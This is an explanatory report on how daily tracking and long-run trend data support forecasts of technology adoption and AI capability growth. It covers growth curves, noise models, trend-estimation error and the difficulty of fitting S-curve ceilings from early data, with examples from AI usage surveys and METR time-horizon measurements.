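# Daily tracking and long-run trends in forecasting technology adoption and AI capability growth

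## What do daily tracking and long-run trend data each measure?

Technology forecasters use past records to estimate how widely people will use a technology or how well it will perform. Daily tracking means following a quantity at short intervals, usually for weeks or months, as when a website's operator counts visitors every day. Long-run trend data cover years or decades, usually with one reading a year, such as a statistical office's annual figures for the share of households with a telephone. Forecasters use both to judge how fast a technology is growing and whether its growth is about to slow.

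### Interval, window and horizon

A forecaster deciding between daily tracking and long-run trends has to choose a sampling interval, a data window and a forecast horizon. The sampling interval is the time between successive readings. The data window is the past period whose readings go into the forecast, and its length is the span. The forecast horizon is how far beyond the last reading the forecast reaches. A forecaster can combine these almost freely. For example, they can collect daily readings for ten years, or use ten yearly readings to forecast next month or 2050.

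Interval and span are easy to confuse, as this invented example shows. Suppose 10 million households will eventually subscribe to a new service, and the yearly counts are as follows.

| End of year | Subscribers (millions) | Added in the year (millions) | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 120% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 118% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 112% |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.85 | 102% |
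| 5 | 3.10 | 1.42 | 85% |
| 6 | 5.00 | 1.90 | 61% |
| 7 | 6.90 | 1.90 | 38% |
| 8 | 8.32 | 1.42 | 21% |
| 9 | 9.17 | 0.85 | 10% |
| 10 | 9.61 | 0.44 | 5% |

One analyst has these ten yearly readings. Another counts subscribers every day for the first three months of year 5 and gets about 90 readings, which rise from 1.68 to 1.98 million. The daily series has about nine times as many readings but covers a fortieth of the span. If the yearly series gives the better forecast, this comparison can't show whether the wider interval helped, because the span differs too. A fair test would change either the interval or the span, but not both. The second analyst could keep only every seventh reading, which widens the interval and leaves the span at three months, or count daily for ten years, which lengthens the span and leaves the interval at one day.

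### Exponential, logistic and Bass curves

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period:

N(t) = N₀ · e^(gt)

Here N₀ is the starting level and g is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. The logarithm of such a quantity rises in a straight line, so a forecaster can fit it with ordinary regression. *Growth Models*, a chapter of a forecasting handbook, fits such a line to IBM's worldwide sales from 1947 to 1964. The fitted trend grows 20% a year, which doubles sales every 3.8 years, and its projections for 1965 to 1967 were all within 3% of actual sales.

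That forecast extended three years ahead from eighteen years of data. The invented daily series also looks exponential, with a doubling time of about 13 months. Extending it at that rate to the end of year 10 gives about 85 million subscribers in a market of 10 million households.

The logistic curve adds a limit:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The inflection point, t₀, is when growth per unit of time peaks, which on a logistic curve happens at exactly half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is nearly exponential with growth rate r, so K is hard to estimate from early readings. The table above follows a logistic curve with K = 10 million, r = 0.8 a year and t₀ at the end of year 6. In its last two columns, percentage growth falls from the start, while the number of new subscribers keeps rising until the inflection point. "Growth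 is slowing" can therefore be true of the percentage years before it is true of the additions, so readers need to know which one the writer means.

The choice of curve matters more over longer horizons. *Growth Models* draws several curves through the same two points for American television ownership, 9% of households in 1950 and 85% in 1959. In 1955, about halfway between them, the exponential curve is at 31% and the logistic at 49%. By 1965 the logistic, with an assumed ceiling of 99%, is at 98%, while the exponential is at an impossible 380%. The actual data fitted neither very well, but they did fit a "modified exponential", which is steepest at the beginning and has no inflection point.

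A model by the marketing scholar Frank Bass covers both shapes. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Bass assumed that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought, and tested the idea on eleven consumer durables. In its usual form the model is:

dN/dt = (p + q · N/m) · (m − N)

The market has m eventual adopters, of whom N have adopted so far. The remaining m − N adopt at a rate of p + q(N/m), where p represents outside influences, such as advertising and the product's own appeal, and q represents imitation, whose effect grows with the share who already have the product. If p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, close to the averages for many past products, non-adopters take up the product at a rate of 3% a year at launch and 22% a year once half the market has it. New adoptions peak after about six years, when 46% of the market has adopted.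 The model becomes the logistic curve if p is zero, and the modified exponential that suited television if q is zero.

Van den Bulte and Joshi (2006), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, point out that p and q apply to every potential buyer and do not describe two separate groups. They then modelled a market with two groups, one of which follows the other's lead. Adoption in such a market can dip between the early and later buyers and then recover, even if the product doesn't change. Their model fitted 33 data series better than the standard model did, which gives forecasters some reason not to treat every mid-course dip as a sign that adoption is nearing its ceiling.

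These curves can take decades to unfold. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the telegraph took nearly 80 years to reach its peak, the landline telephone 60 years to reach 80% adoption, colour television 15 years and social media 12. The end points are not quite comparable, but the durations vary widely. Ten years of data would cover most of the rise of social media but only a sixth of the time the telephone took.

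### Adoption and capability

The data can measure either adoption, meaning how much people use or buy a technology, or capability, meaning what the technology can do. Adoption measures include the number of users, the number of firms using the technology, units sold, and money spent.

Surveys of the same technology at the same time can give very different adoption rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in their jobs, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. Firms with 250 or more employees are only 0.9% of American firms, but they employ 56% of the workers and are the most likely to adopt AI. In *The Microstructure of AI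 Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, the same survey gives an adoption rate of 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also attributes the disagreement between surveys mostly to measurement. Growth rates differ too. In Allen's comparison, adoption by firms grew 68% in the year to September 2025, while use by workers grew 31% in the year to November.

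The usual measure of AI capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks scored by the share a model solves. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so they must level off even if models keep improving. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports a measure without that built-in limit, called the task time horizon. This is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures.

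In practice, the test tasks still limit how long a time horizon can be measured reliably. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

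The two kinds of measure also differ in frequency. A company can count its users every day, but METR adds a reading only when it has tested another model, which takes at least one or two weeks of work, and it skips some models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, contains both kinds of data. The median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% in a month. The agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The spending figure measures adoption and the success rate measures capability, so the growth rate of one can't be used as the growth rate of the other. The 62% increase also covers only one month, and if spending kept growing at that rate for a year, it would increase more than 300-fold.

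### What moves a daily figure besides the trend

In the invented daily series, the trend adds about 3,300 subscribers a day, less than 0.2% of the total. Several other factors can change a daily figure far more, especially when it measures activity rather than subscriptions.

The most regular changes in usage are cycles. Requests to the hosted AI models studied in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) are lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and highest between 3 and 4 in the afternoon. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) reports that students use a learning assistant most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays. The school year produces a slower and larger swing. According to OpenAI, American messages to ChatGPT about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week in term time and stay above 180 million in summer, a drop of roughly 60%.

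A short window can turn such a swing into a false trend. Futurism reported that traffic to OpenAI's models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, fell from an average of 79.6 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day in May 2025 to 36.7 billion in June. If traffic had kept falling at that monthly rate, it would have been below 4 billion tokens a day in September. TechRadar reported that it was 78.3 billion on 18 September. Both outlets treated these numbers as a measure of ChatGPT use in general, but traffic on one platform is weak evidence of that.

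Two years earlier, when ChatGPT use dipped in the summer of 2023, the AI researcher François Chollet gave a reasonable argument for the same mistake. He told Fortune (2023) that seasonal dips show up only in fully mature apps, because in a real boom the growth in new users outweighs any seasonal decline. Early iPhone adoption, for example, had not paused for the summer. But *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) cites a figure of about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, so evidently a product's use can vary strongly by season while the product still has much room to grow.

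Shocks are irregular. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) tracks requests to a university course's chatbot through September 2024. The early peaks were 16 and 19 requests a day, and there were 92 on the day of the first exam. That spike came from the exam and faded afterward. Other shocks last. If a large employer buys subscriptions for its whole staff, the total jumps and later growth starts from the higher level. In this report, volatility means the size of these lasting random shocks, which add up over time.

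Measurement error is the gap between a reading and the true value, and it does not affect the next true value. It may come from a small sample, a respondent who does not know the answer, or a faulty counter. Its effect on a growth rate depends on whether the error stays the same from one reading to the next. An error that multiplies all readings by the same factor changes the level but not the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error in the human working times would shift the models' task time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

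Finally, the definition can change. Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked American firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services"; from November, it asked about use in any business function. Allen's figures imply that about 10% of firms said yes in September and 18% in December. In manufacturing, the reported rate was 159% higher under the new question than under the old one, and very little of that difference can be growth. Capability measures have the same weakness. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

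### Where things stand, and where growth will bend

People use these data to answer two questions. The first is where things stand now, such as how many firms use AI this month or how many servers a company will need on Tuesday afternoon. Answering it requires recent readings, a stable definition and some knowledge of the cycles, and a long history adds little. For example, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports results from a survey run every two weeks, in which between 17% and 20% of businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to May 2026.

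The other question is where growth will reach an inflection point or a ceiling. Estimating either requires readings over a period long enough for the growth rate itself to change visibly. Over the three months of the invented daily series, the underlying growth rate falls from 67% to 64% a year, a change that an ordinary weekend dip in the counts would hide. Over the first five years of the yearly series, annual growth falls from 120% to 85%.

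## How much does a day, a month or a year of data say about the trend?

More frequent readings improve an estimate of the growth rate when measurement error moves the data away from the trend, though a longer span of data helps more. They don't improve the estimate when lasting shocks cause the deviations. Most real series contain some of both.

### When shocks last

A common model for lasting shocks treats the logarithm of the quantity, X = ln N, as a random walk with drift. Over an interval of Δ years it changes by

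X(t + Δ) − X(t) = μΔ + σ√Δ · ε

Here μ is the drift, the yearly growth rate on the logarithmic scale, where a change of 0.01 is about 1%. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the total of one year's shocks, and ε is drawn anew from the standard normal distribution for each interval. The trend grows in proportion to Δ, but the typical size of the combined shocks grows only with √Δ because independent shocks partly cancel.

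To estimate μ, an analyst can add up all the observed changes and divide by the span T. But in that sum every reading between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and drops out. What remains is

estimate of μ = (X(T) − X(0)) / T

The sum of the shocks over the whole span has variance σ²T. Dividing the total change by T gives a trend estimate with variance σ²/T and standard error σ/√T. This estimate uses only the first and last values, so taking daily readings in between neither changes it nor reduces its error.

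Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, derived this for share prices, where μ is the expected return. The volatility of the American stock market averaged 20.4% a year from 1926 to 1978. Even with those 52 years of data, the formula gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, on an average return of about 8% a year above Treasury bills.

Suppose a technology's use has μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.15 a year. Use typically grows about 35% a year and doubles in 2.3 years. The chance that a change over Δ years has the same sign as the trend is Φ(μ√Δ/σ), which is Φ(2√Δ) in this example. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

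| Interval | Change due to the trend | Typical size of the shock | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 54% |
| Week | 0.006 | 0.021 | 61% |
| Month | 0.025 | 0.043 | 72% |
| Year | 0.30 | 0.15 | 98% |

In a year of steady underlying growth, someone who checks daily would see about 198 rises and 167 falls. Counting rises and falls is a worse way to detect the trend than measuring the change from the start of the year to the end. On average, the surplus of rises over falls is 1.6 standard errors above zero, while the change over the year is 2 standard errors above zero.

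After three months of data, the standard error of the drift is 0.30, as large as the drift itself. A 95% interval around the true value would run from −0.29 to 0.89, or anything from a 25% yearly decline to yearly growth of more than 140%. After four years, the standard error is 0.075 and the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.45, which means doubling times between about 4.5 and 1.5 years. That range is still wide, and any error in the drift estimate adds up over the forecast horizon. Getting the standard error down to 0.03 would take 25 years of data, and few technologies keep one growth rate for that long.

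The result also holds for models in which the growth rate depends on the level, such as logistic growth with random shocks. These models belong to a broad family called diffusion processes. *A review of asymptotic theory of estimating functions* (2017) describes it as well known that the drift of such a process "cannot be estimated consistently" over a fixed span, meaning that the error does not shrink to zero however many readings the analyst adds. *A review on asymptotic inference in stochastic differential equations with mixed-effects* (2020) adds that consistent estimation is possible if the span grows, even if the sampling interval stays the same.

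### Why frequent readings estimate volatility well

Volatility is different because the analyst estimates it from squared changes. Positive and negative shocks cancel in a sum of changes, but their squares do not, so every extra reading adds information about volatility. The trend has little effect on the estimate because, over one day in the example, the typical shock is almost ten times as large as the trend's contribution, and about 90 times as large once both are squared.

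With n changes, the standard error of σ is roughly σ/√(2n). Three months of daily readings give about 90 changes, so the standard error is 7% or 8% of σ. With four yearly changes, it is about 35%. Merton finds that, for the variance σ², annual data give a standard error about nineteen times as large as daily data from the same period.

A good estimate of σ is useful even when the drift μ is unknown. A company can use it to work out how much spare server capacity it needs for next week, since over a week the shocks matter more than the trend. It also shows how much data is needed to estimate μ to a given precision. After three months, the analyst in the example knows little about μ but can calculate from σ/√T that a standard error of 0.05 will take about nine years of data.

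*Efficient estimation for ergodic diffusion processes sampled at high frequency* (2024) notes that the sampling frequency need only be high relative to the time scale on which the process moves, so a quantity that changes slowly can be measured less often than one that changes quickly.

Measuring too often can bias estimates of volatility. Merton's example is a share whose last trade of the day was an hour before the market closed. The missing hour biases the variance by only 0.6% if changes are measured over a week, but by 16.7% if they are measured over a six-hour trading day. The problem is worse for an index of many shares, because some of its prices are always out of date. Part of each day's change then appears in the next day's index, and an analyst who ignores this will underestimate volatility. A usage total that combines regions reporting at different hours would have the same problem.

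### When the readings are noisy

Now suppose there are no lasting shocks. The logarithm of the quantity follows a straight line, and each reading misses it by an independent error with standard deviation s. If the analyst fits the line by regression, the variance of its slope is s² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the reading times from their midpoint. For n evenly spaced readings over a span T, those squared distances average about T²/12, so

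variance of the slope ≈ 12s² / (nT²)

Here the readings in the middle do affect the estimate. Doubling the sampling frequency doubles n, which halves the variance. Doubling the span at the same frequency doubles n and quadruples T², which cuts the variance to one eighth. A longer span helps more because an error of a given size tilts a long line less than a short one.

The table compares the standard error of the growth rate under the two models, with σ = 0.15 for the lasting shocks and s = 0.05 for the measurement error.

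| Data | Readings | Lasting shocks only | Measurement error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly for 3 months | 13 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Daily for 3 months | 91 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Monthly for 4 years | 48 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| Daily for 4 years | 1,461 | 0.075 | 0.001 |

River monitoring in New Zealand comes close to the pure measurement-error case. In *Parametric study of E. coli incidence*, Marsland, McLachlan and Tuffley (2021) analysed bacteria counts from 135 sites, most of them sampled monthly. Heavy rain can cause a real surge in bacteria, but the surge passes within days, before the next monthly reading, so it behaves like measurement error when estimating a trend. The scatter is very large, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale.

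Marsland and his co-authors calculated the smallest trend that would exceed its own standard error, which they call a very minimal requirement. With five years of data, that trend is 13% a year for monthly readings and 6.4% for weekly readings. With ten years of monthly readings, it is 4.7%, so 120 readings over ten years can detect a smaller trend than 260 over five. For a council that wants an answer within five years, though, they recommend sampling more often.

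At one of their sites, Teachers College on the Manawatū river, readings from early 2013 to mid-2017 suggested that bacteria levels were falling by about 15% a year. After several very high readings, the fitted trend became a rise of 4% a year. Neither trend was much larger than its standard error. Marsland and colleagues conclude that the data can't show whether the water ever improved, since independent random readings typically produce patterns like this.

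### Telling lasting shocks from measurement error

If a series contains both kinds of noise, a growth estimate from only the first and last readings has variance σ²/T + 2s²/T². More readings in between can average away the measurement error, but they can't reduce σ²/T. With σ = 0.15 and s = 0.05, two readings three months apart give a standard error of 0.41, and extra readings between them can't bring it below 0.30. Two readings four years apart give a standard error of 0.077, and the limit is 0.075, so thousands of readings in between would barely improve the estimate.

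The analyst therefore needs to estimate σ and s, and can do so by comparing changes over different intervals. Once the trend is subtracted, the variance of a change over Δ years is σ²Δ + 2s². The first term comes from lasting shocks and grows in proportion to the interval, while the second comes from measurement error and is the same at every interval.

| Interval | Typical change, lasting shocks only | Measurement error only | Both |
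|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.8% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Week | 2.1% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| Month | 4.3% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Year | 15% | 7.1% | 17% |

If the analyst plots the variance against the interval, the slope of the line estimates σ² and its height at zero estimates 2s². Without this step, someone who treated daily changes in the mixed series as pure shocks would put the volatility at 1.36 a year, nine times its true value. *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* uses the same kind of comparison and strongly rejects the random walk for weekly American stock returns from 1962 to 1985, so the model is only an approximation even for stock prices, its best-known application.

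A quicker check is whether successive changes tend to reverse. A reading that is too high produces a rise and then a fall, so neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5 if all the variation comes from measurement error. The correlation is zero if it all comes from lasting shocks.

Surveyors and astronomers face the same problem when they estimate how fast a station on the Earth's crust is moving. *Study of Astronomical and Geodetic Series using the Allan Variance* (Malkin, 2011) gives formulas for the variance of the estimated velocity under three kinds of noise. With white noise, meaning independent errors, the variance follows the regression formula above, and with a random walk it is σ²/T. With flicker noise, whose disturbances fade slowly, the variance falls with the square of the span but hardly depends on the number of readings.

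The Allan variance helps to identify the type of noise. The analyst averages the readings in blocks, takes half the mean squared difference between neighbouring averages, and repeats this with longer blocks. As the blocks lengthen, the result falls if white noise dominates, stays level for flicker noise and rises for a random walk. Malkin advises removing seasonal cycles first and cites evidence that the method needs at least several hundred readings. Daily usage counts reach that number in a year or two. METR's task time horizons are far fewer, covering 26 AI systems in Fithian's re-analysis.

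The same quantity can show different types of noise when it is measured with different techniques. *Application of the Allan Variance to Time Series Analysis* (2016) reports that most station positions measured by GPS show flicker noise, while positions from three other techniques show white noise.

Frequent readings reveal independent errors quickly, but they help much less in deciding whether a shock is permanent or fades over a few years. Perron and Shiller (1984), in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, calculated how often three statistical tests would distinguish a random walk from a series that gradually returns to a fixed level. In a wide range of cases, the success rate of two of the tests depended more on the length of time the data covered than on the number of readings. The third was a runs test, which uses only the pattern of rises and falls, and its success rate fell rapidly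 once readings became frequent enough.

Choosing the wrong model affects the stated uncertainty more than the estimate of the trend. *A better way to estimate population trends* (Humbert, Mills and colleagues, 2009) compared ordinary regression, a random-walk model and a state-space model, which estimates both σ and s. The comparison used simulated animal populations with known growth rates, lasting shocks and counting errors, with 5,000 series for each combination of settings. All three methods estimated the trend with little bias, but regression's confidence intervals were far too narrow once the variance of the yearly shocks reached a tenth of that of the counting errors.

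Regression's intervals were too narrow, and longer series made them worse. In regression's formula, the standard error shrinks with T to the power 1.5, but when shocks are lasting, the true standard error shrinks only with the square root of T. The random-walk model's intervals were too wide when counting errors were large. The state-space model's coverage was close to correct throughout, and losing half the counts did it little harm. Humbert and colleagues therefore suggest that ecologists skip some years and spend the savings on better counts or a longer series.

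Studies of real animals fit this pattern. In *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends*, state-space and linear models gave similar trends. In *Evaluating abundance and trends in a Hawaiian avian community using state-space analysis*, Camp, Brinck and colleagues (2016) found weaker evidence of trends with state-space models than with linear regression. A forecaster who fits a straight line to log usage or log capability and quotes the regression's error margin is probably overconfident for the same reason.

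### Errors that linger and cycles that repeat

The regression formula assumes that each error is independent of the one before. But whatever pushes a reading above the line on Monday is often still there on Tuesday. Statisticians call this persistence autocorrelation and measure it by φ, the correlation between one error and the next.

*Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) calculates how much harder autocorrelation makes it to detect trends in environmental records such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. For a given amount of scatter, an autocorrelation of φ multiplies the standard error of the trend by about √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), which is 1.73 when φ = 0.5. With monthly data, a scatter of 10% and a true trend of 5% a decade, an analyst needs 16.3 years of data for a 90% chance of detecting the trend if the errors are independent, and 23.4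 years if φ = 0.5.

At φ = 0.5, three monthly readings give only as much information as one independent reading. If the errors fade at a steady rate, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive months implies about 0.98 between consecutive days. Switching from monthly to daily data therefore gives 30 times as many readings, but the equivalent of only about 4% more independent ones.

Estimating the strength of the autocorrelation, φ, also takes time. For an ozone station in Japan, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that detecting a trend of 3% a decade would take 13.6 years. If φ were estimated from only two years of monthly data, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years. A sudden shift in level, which a change of instrument can cause, may lengthen the wait by half or more.

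Daily and weekly cycles are easier to deal with if the data cover many of them. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), Tschisgale and Wulff gave one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no significant drift over the period. Cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, and together they moved the score by 0.14 from peak to trough. Someone who tested the model once at a peak and once at a trough could have concluded that its ability had changed.

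Averaging over whole weeks removed most of the variation, leaving the weekly averages almost flat. Subtracting an average daily pattern would have worked less well, because the pattern differed between days of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that the cycles come from the load on the company's servers, but they tested only one model on one task.

A weekly pattern from one product may not hold for another. The learning assistant described earlier had its lowest use on Sundays, but OpenAI reports that coursework messages to ChatGPT from the US increase on Sunday evenings. Chollet told Fortune that apps for work and school tend to be used less at weekends, while leisure apps are used more.

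Yearly cycles distort trend estimates most when the data cover only a short period. With many years of monthly data, an analyst can include a seasonal pattern in the model, and Weatherhead and colleagues say that estimating it hardly affects the precision of the trend. Three months of data are not enough to estimate that pattern. Suppose use grows at 0.30 a year and also swings 10% above and below its trend with the seasons. Over the three months in which the seasonal decline is steepest, use would appear to shrink at a rate of 0.27 a year, whether the analyst took readings every week or every hour. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would remove the swing, but that takes at least thirteen months of readings.

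## Why does early data say so little about the plateau and the turning point?

The standard errors in the previous section were based on a constant growth rate. Forecasting a plateau also requires an estimate of how growth slows, and growth has hardly slowed while a technology has few users. Early data can therefore give a good estimate of the initial growth rate and still fit almost any ceiling.

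### How little the ceiling changes early readings

On a logistic curve, growth per unit of time is

y′ = k · H(y) · y, where H(y) = 1 − y/L

Here y is the current level, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling (r and K in the first section). H is the damping term. If H stayed at 1, growth would be exponential. It is still 0.95 when y reaches 5% of L, and it falls to 0.5 at the inflection point. Readings contain information about L only to the extent that H has moved away from 1.

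Suppose 1% of households own a product, and the ceiling could be either 20% or 100%. The table measures time in doubling periods, each equal to the doubling time at the initial rate k.

| Doubling periods | Pure exponential | Ceiling 20% | Ceiling 100%, same k | Ceiling 100%, refitted k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.48 | 3.88 | 3.39 |
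| 3 | 8 | 5.93 | 7.48 | 6.07 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 28.8 |

With the same k, the two curves differ by 4% after one period and by 26% after three. A forecaster who knew k could probably detect that difference, but k has to be estimated from the same readings. The curve in the last column has a ceiling of 100%, a slightly higher start and a k that is 12% lower. It stays within 3% of the curve with the 20% ceiling for three doubling periods, but by the sixth it is almost twice as high.

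More readings can separate these two curves if measurement error is the only problem. With independent errors of 5%, about 40 readings spread over the three periods would put the curves two standard errors apart. If the record stopped one period earlier, the same separation would take about 350 readings. Lasting shocks are harder to overcome. With a doubling period of one year and volatility of 0.15, as in the previous section's example, the curves are only about half a standard error apart after three years, no matter how often the analyst takes readings.

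The ceiling affects the readings more as the curve matures. The next table shows how much each reading on the curve with the 20% ceiling would rise if k or L were 10% higher. This curve reaches its inflection point after 4.2 doubling periods.

| Doubling periods | Reading | Effect of a 10% higher k | Effect of a 10% higher L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | +6.4% | +0.4% |
| 3 | 5.93 | +15% | +2.4% |
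| 6 | 15.4 | +8.4% | +7.4% |
| 8 | 18.6 | +3.0% | +9.2% |

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe the same pattern for S-shaped curves (sigmoids). They cite Daly and co-authors, who analysed a growth model using Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the data depend on each parameter. Early readings were sensitive to k and largely insensitive to the ceiling, L. After the inflection point, this reversed. A forecaster estimating the ceiling therefore needs late readings, because extra early ones mostly refine the estimate of k.

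### Ceilings that perfect data cannot reveal

If growth is exactly logistic, three error-free readings are enough to calculate k, L and the inflection point. With realistic errors, the ceiling is still identifiable, but only weakly. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the real difficulty is greater, because there is usually no reason to think that growth is exactly logistic. Under the logistic term H = 1 − y/L, damping increases in proportion to the level already reached, but many other damping terms also produce an S-shaped curve.

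One of their examples is

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

This damping term equals 1 until y reaches half the ceiling L, then falls linearly to zero. Growth is therefore exponential up to L/2, which is also the inflection point. They plot such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four coincide until y = 0.25, where the lowest one starts to bend. Before that point, you could not tell them apart even with infinitely many error-free readings. There is also no early slowdown to serve as a warning, because percentage growth stays constant until the amount added per period peaks.

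Real adoption could behave like this if early and late buyers differ. The usual account divides buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards, and the inflection point falls between the two majorities. All the early data come from the first two groups. If the later groups respond to different things, the early data contain no information about how those groups will behave.

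Sandberg and his co-authors simulate two versions of a contagion in a population where a tenth of people belong to group A and the rest to group B. In the first version, 30% of group A and 80% of group B are immune, and people become infectious after a day. In the second, 10% of group A is immune and nobody in group B is, but people in group B take ten days to become infectious. The case counts match for about 18 days and then diverge widely, so no single forecast based on that early period could be right about both.

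Even data that reach the inflection point may not determine the ceiling. In another of their examples, several curves are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5, after which H falls at different speeds. The slopes they use give ceilings from 0.67 to 1. The inflection point comes at 50% of the ceiling on a logistic curve, but at 37% on a Gompertz curve, another common S-shape. If ownership of a product grew fastest when 30% of households had it, the logistic curve would imply a ceiling of 60% and the Gompertz curve one of 82%.

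Fit to past data is a poor way to choose between such curves. Sandberg and co-authors quote a 1998 paper by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated series from known curves and found that measures of fit gave inadequate guidance about which curve had generated the data. An analyst who assumes the logistic curve will get an estimate of the ceiling with an error margin, but the margin will usually be too narrow because it ignores the possibility that a different curve is correct.

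Theodore Modis, a physicist who has fitted logistic curves to many thousands of series, has more confidence in the logistic shape. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he treats logistic growth as a natural law for anything that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, and he accepts a good fit over a large section of the curve as evidence that the law applies. This test is reasonable late in the process, but a forecaster with only the first few percent of the curve cannot apply it.

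Modis's own example also shows how much the forecast depends on judgement. Fitting Microsoft's quarterly revenue and fitting its cumulative revenue give forecasts that he calls "dramatically different". The first method suits a company that will last and the second suits one that won't, and Modis chooses between them based on which kind of company he thinks Microsoft is.

### Fits that place the turning point at the present

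Fits to partial curves also tend to place the inflection point too early. Sandberg and colleagues ran another simulated contagion and fitted a new logistic curve at successive dates. The true inflection point came at about day 20, but until then the estimate stayed close to the date of the forecast. The estimated ceiling similarly tends to be about twice the current level, which is the same error because a logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling.

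Modis reports this bias from his own practice. Fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make the bias worse. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points the most weight. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He fairly points out that this was within the expected error, so the correction reduces the bias but doesn't make the ceiling precise.

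A logistic fit that puts the inflection point close to the latest reading is weak evidence that growth is about to slow, because a fit made a year earlier would probably have put it close to the latest reading at that time. The same caution applies to a sigmoid fitted to METR's task time horizons.

Forecasters have made this error repeatedly with oil production. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected later forecasts of an imminent peak, which kept appearing while production kept rising. Not all of these came from fitting a sigmoid, so that method doesn't explain all the errors. But the forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to expect a limit, since oil is finite, and they still got the date wrong.

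### How much of the curve is enough?

The simulations with the most fits come from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994). Modis and Alain Debecker fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data, varying the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20% with 90% confidence. Modis's 2007 article gives 95% for what seems to be the same result, so the confidence level is unclear.

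Half the curve means data up to the inflection point. At that stage, a product that 25% of households own would have a forecast ceiling of 50%, give or take 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the inflection point has already arrived, so there is no need to forecast it. The rule also assumes that the data follow a logistic curve. In the same simulations, a growth rate 10% lower could be offset by a ceiling up to twice as high.

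Cook (2025) got more discouraging results from a smaller exercise, described in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*. He generated 16 readings at random times from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. He planned to repeat this 1,000 times for each time range.

| Last possible reading | Level reached, as share of ceiling | Range of fitted ceilings |
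|---|---|---|
| t = −2 | 12% | Software found no solution |
| t = 0 (inflection point) | 50% | Software found no solution |
| t = 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| t = 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

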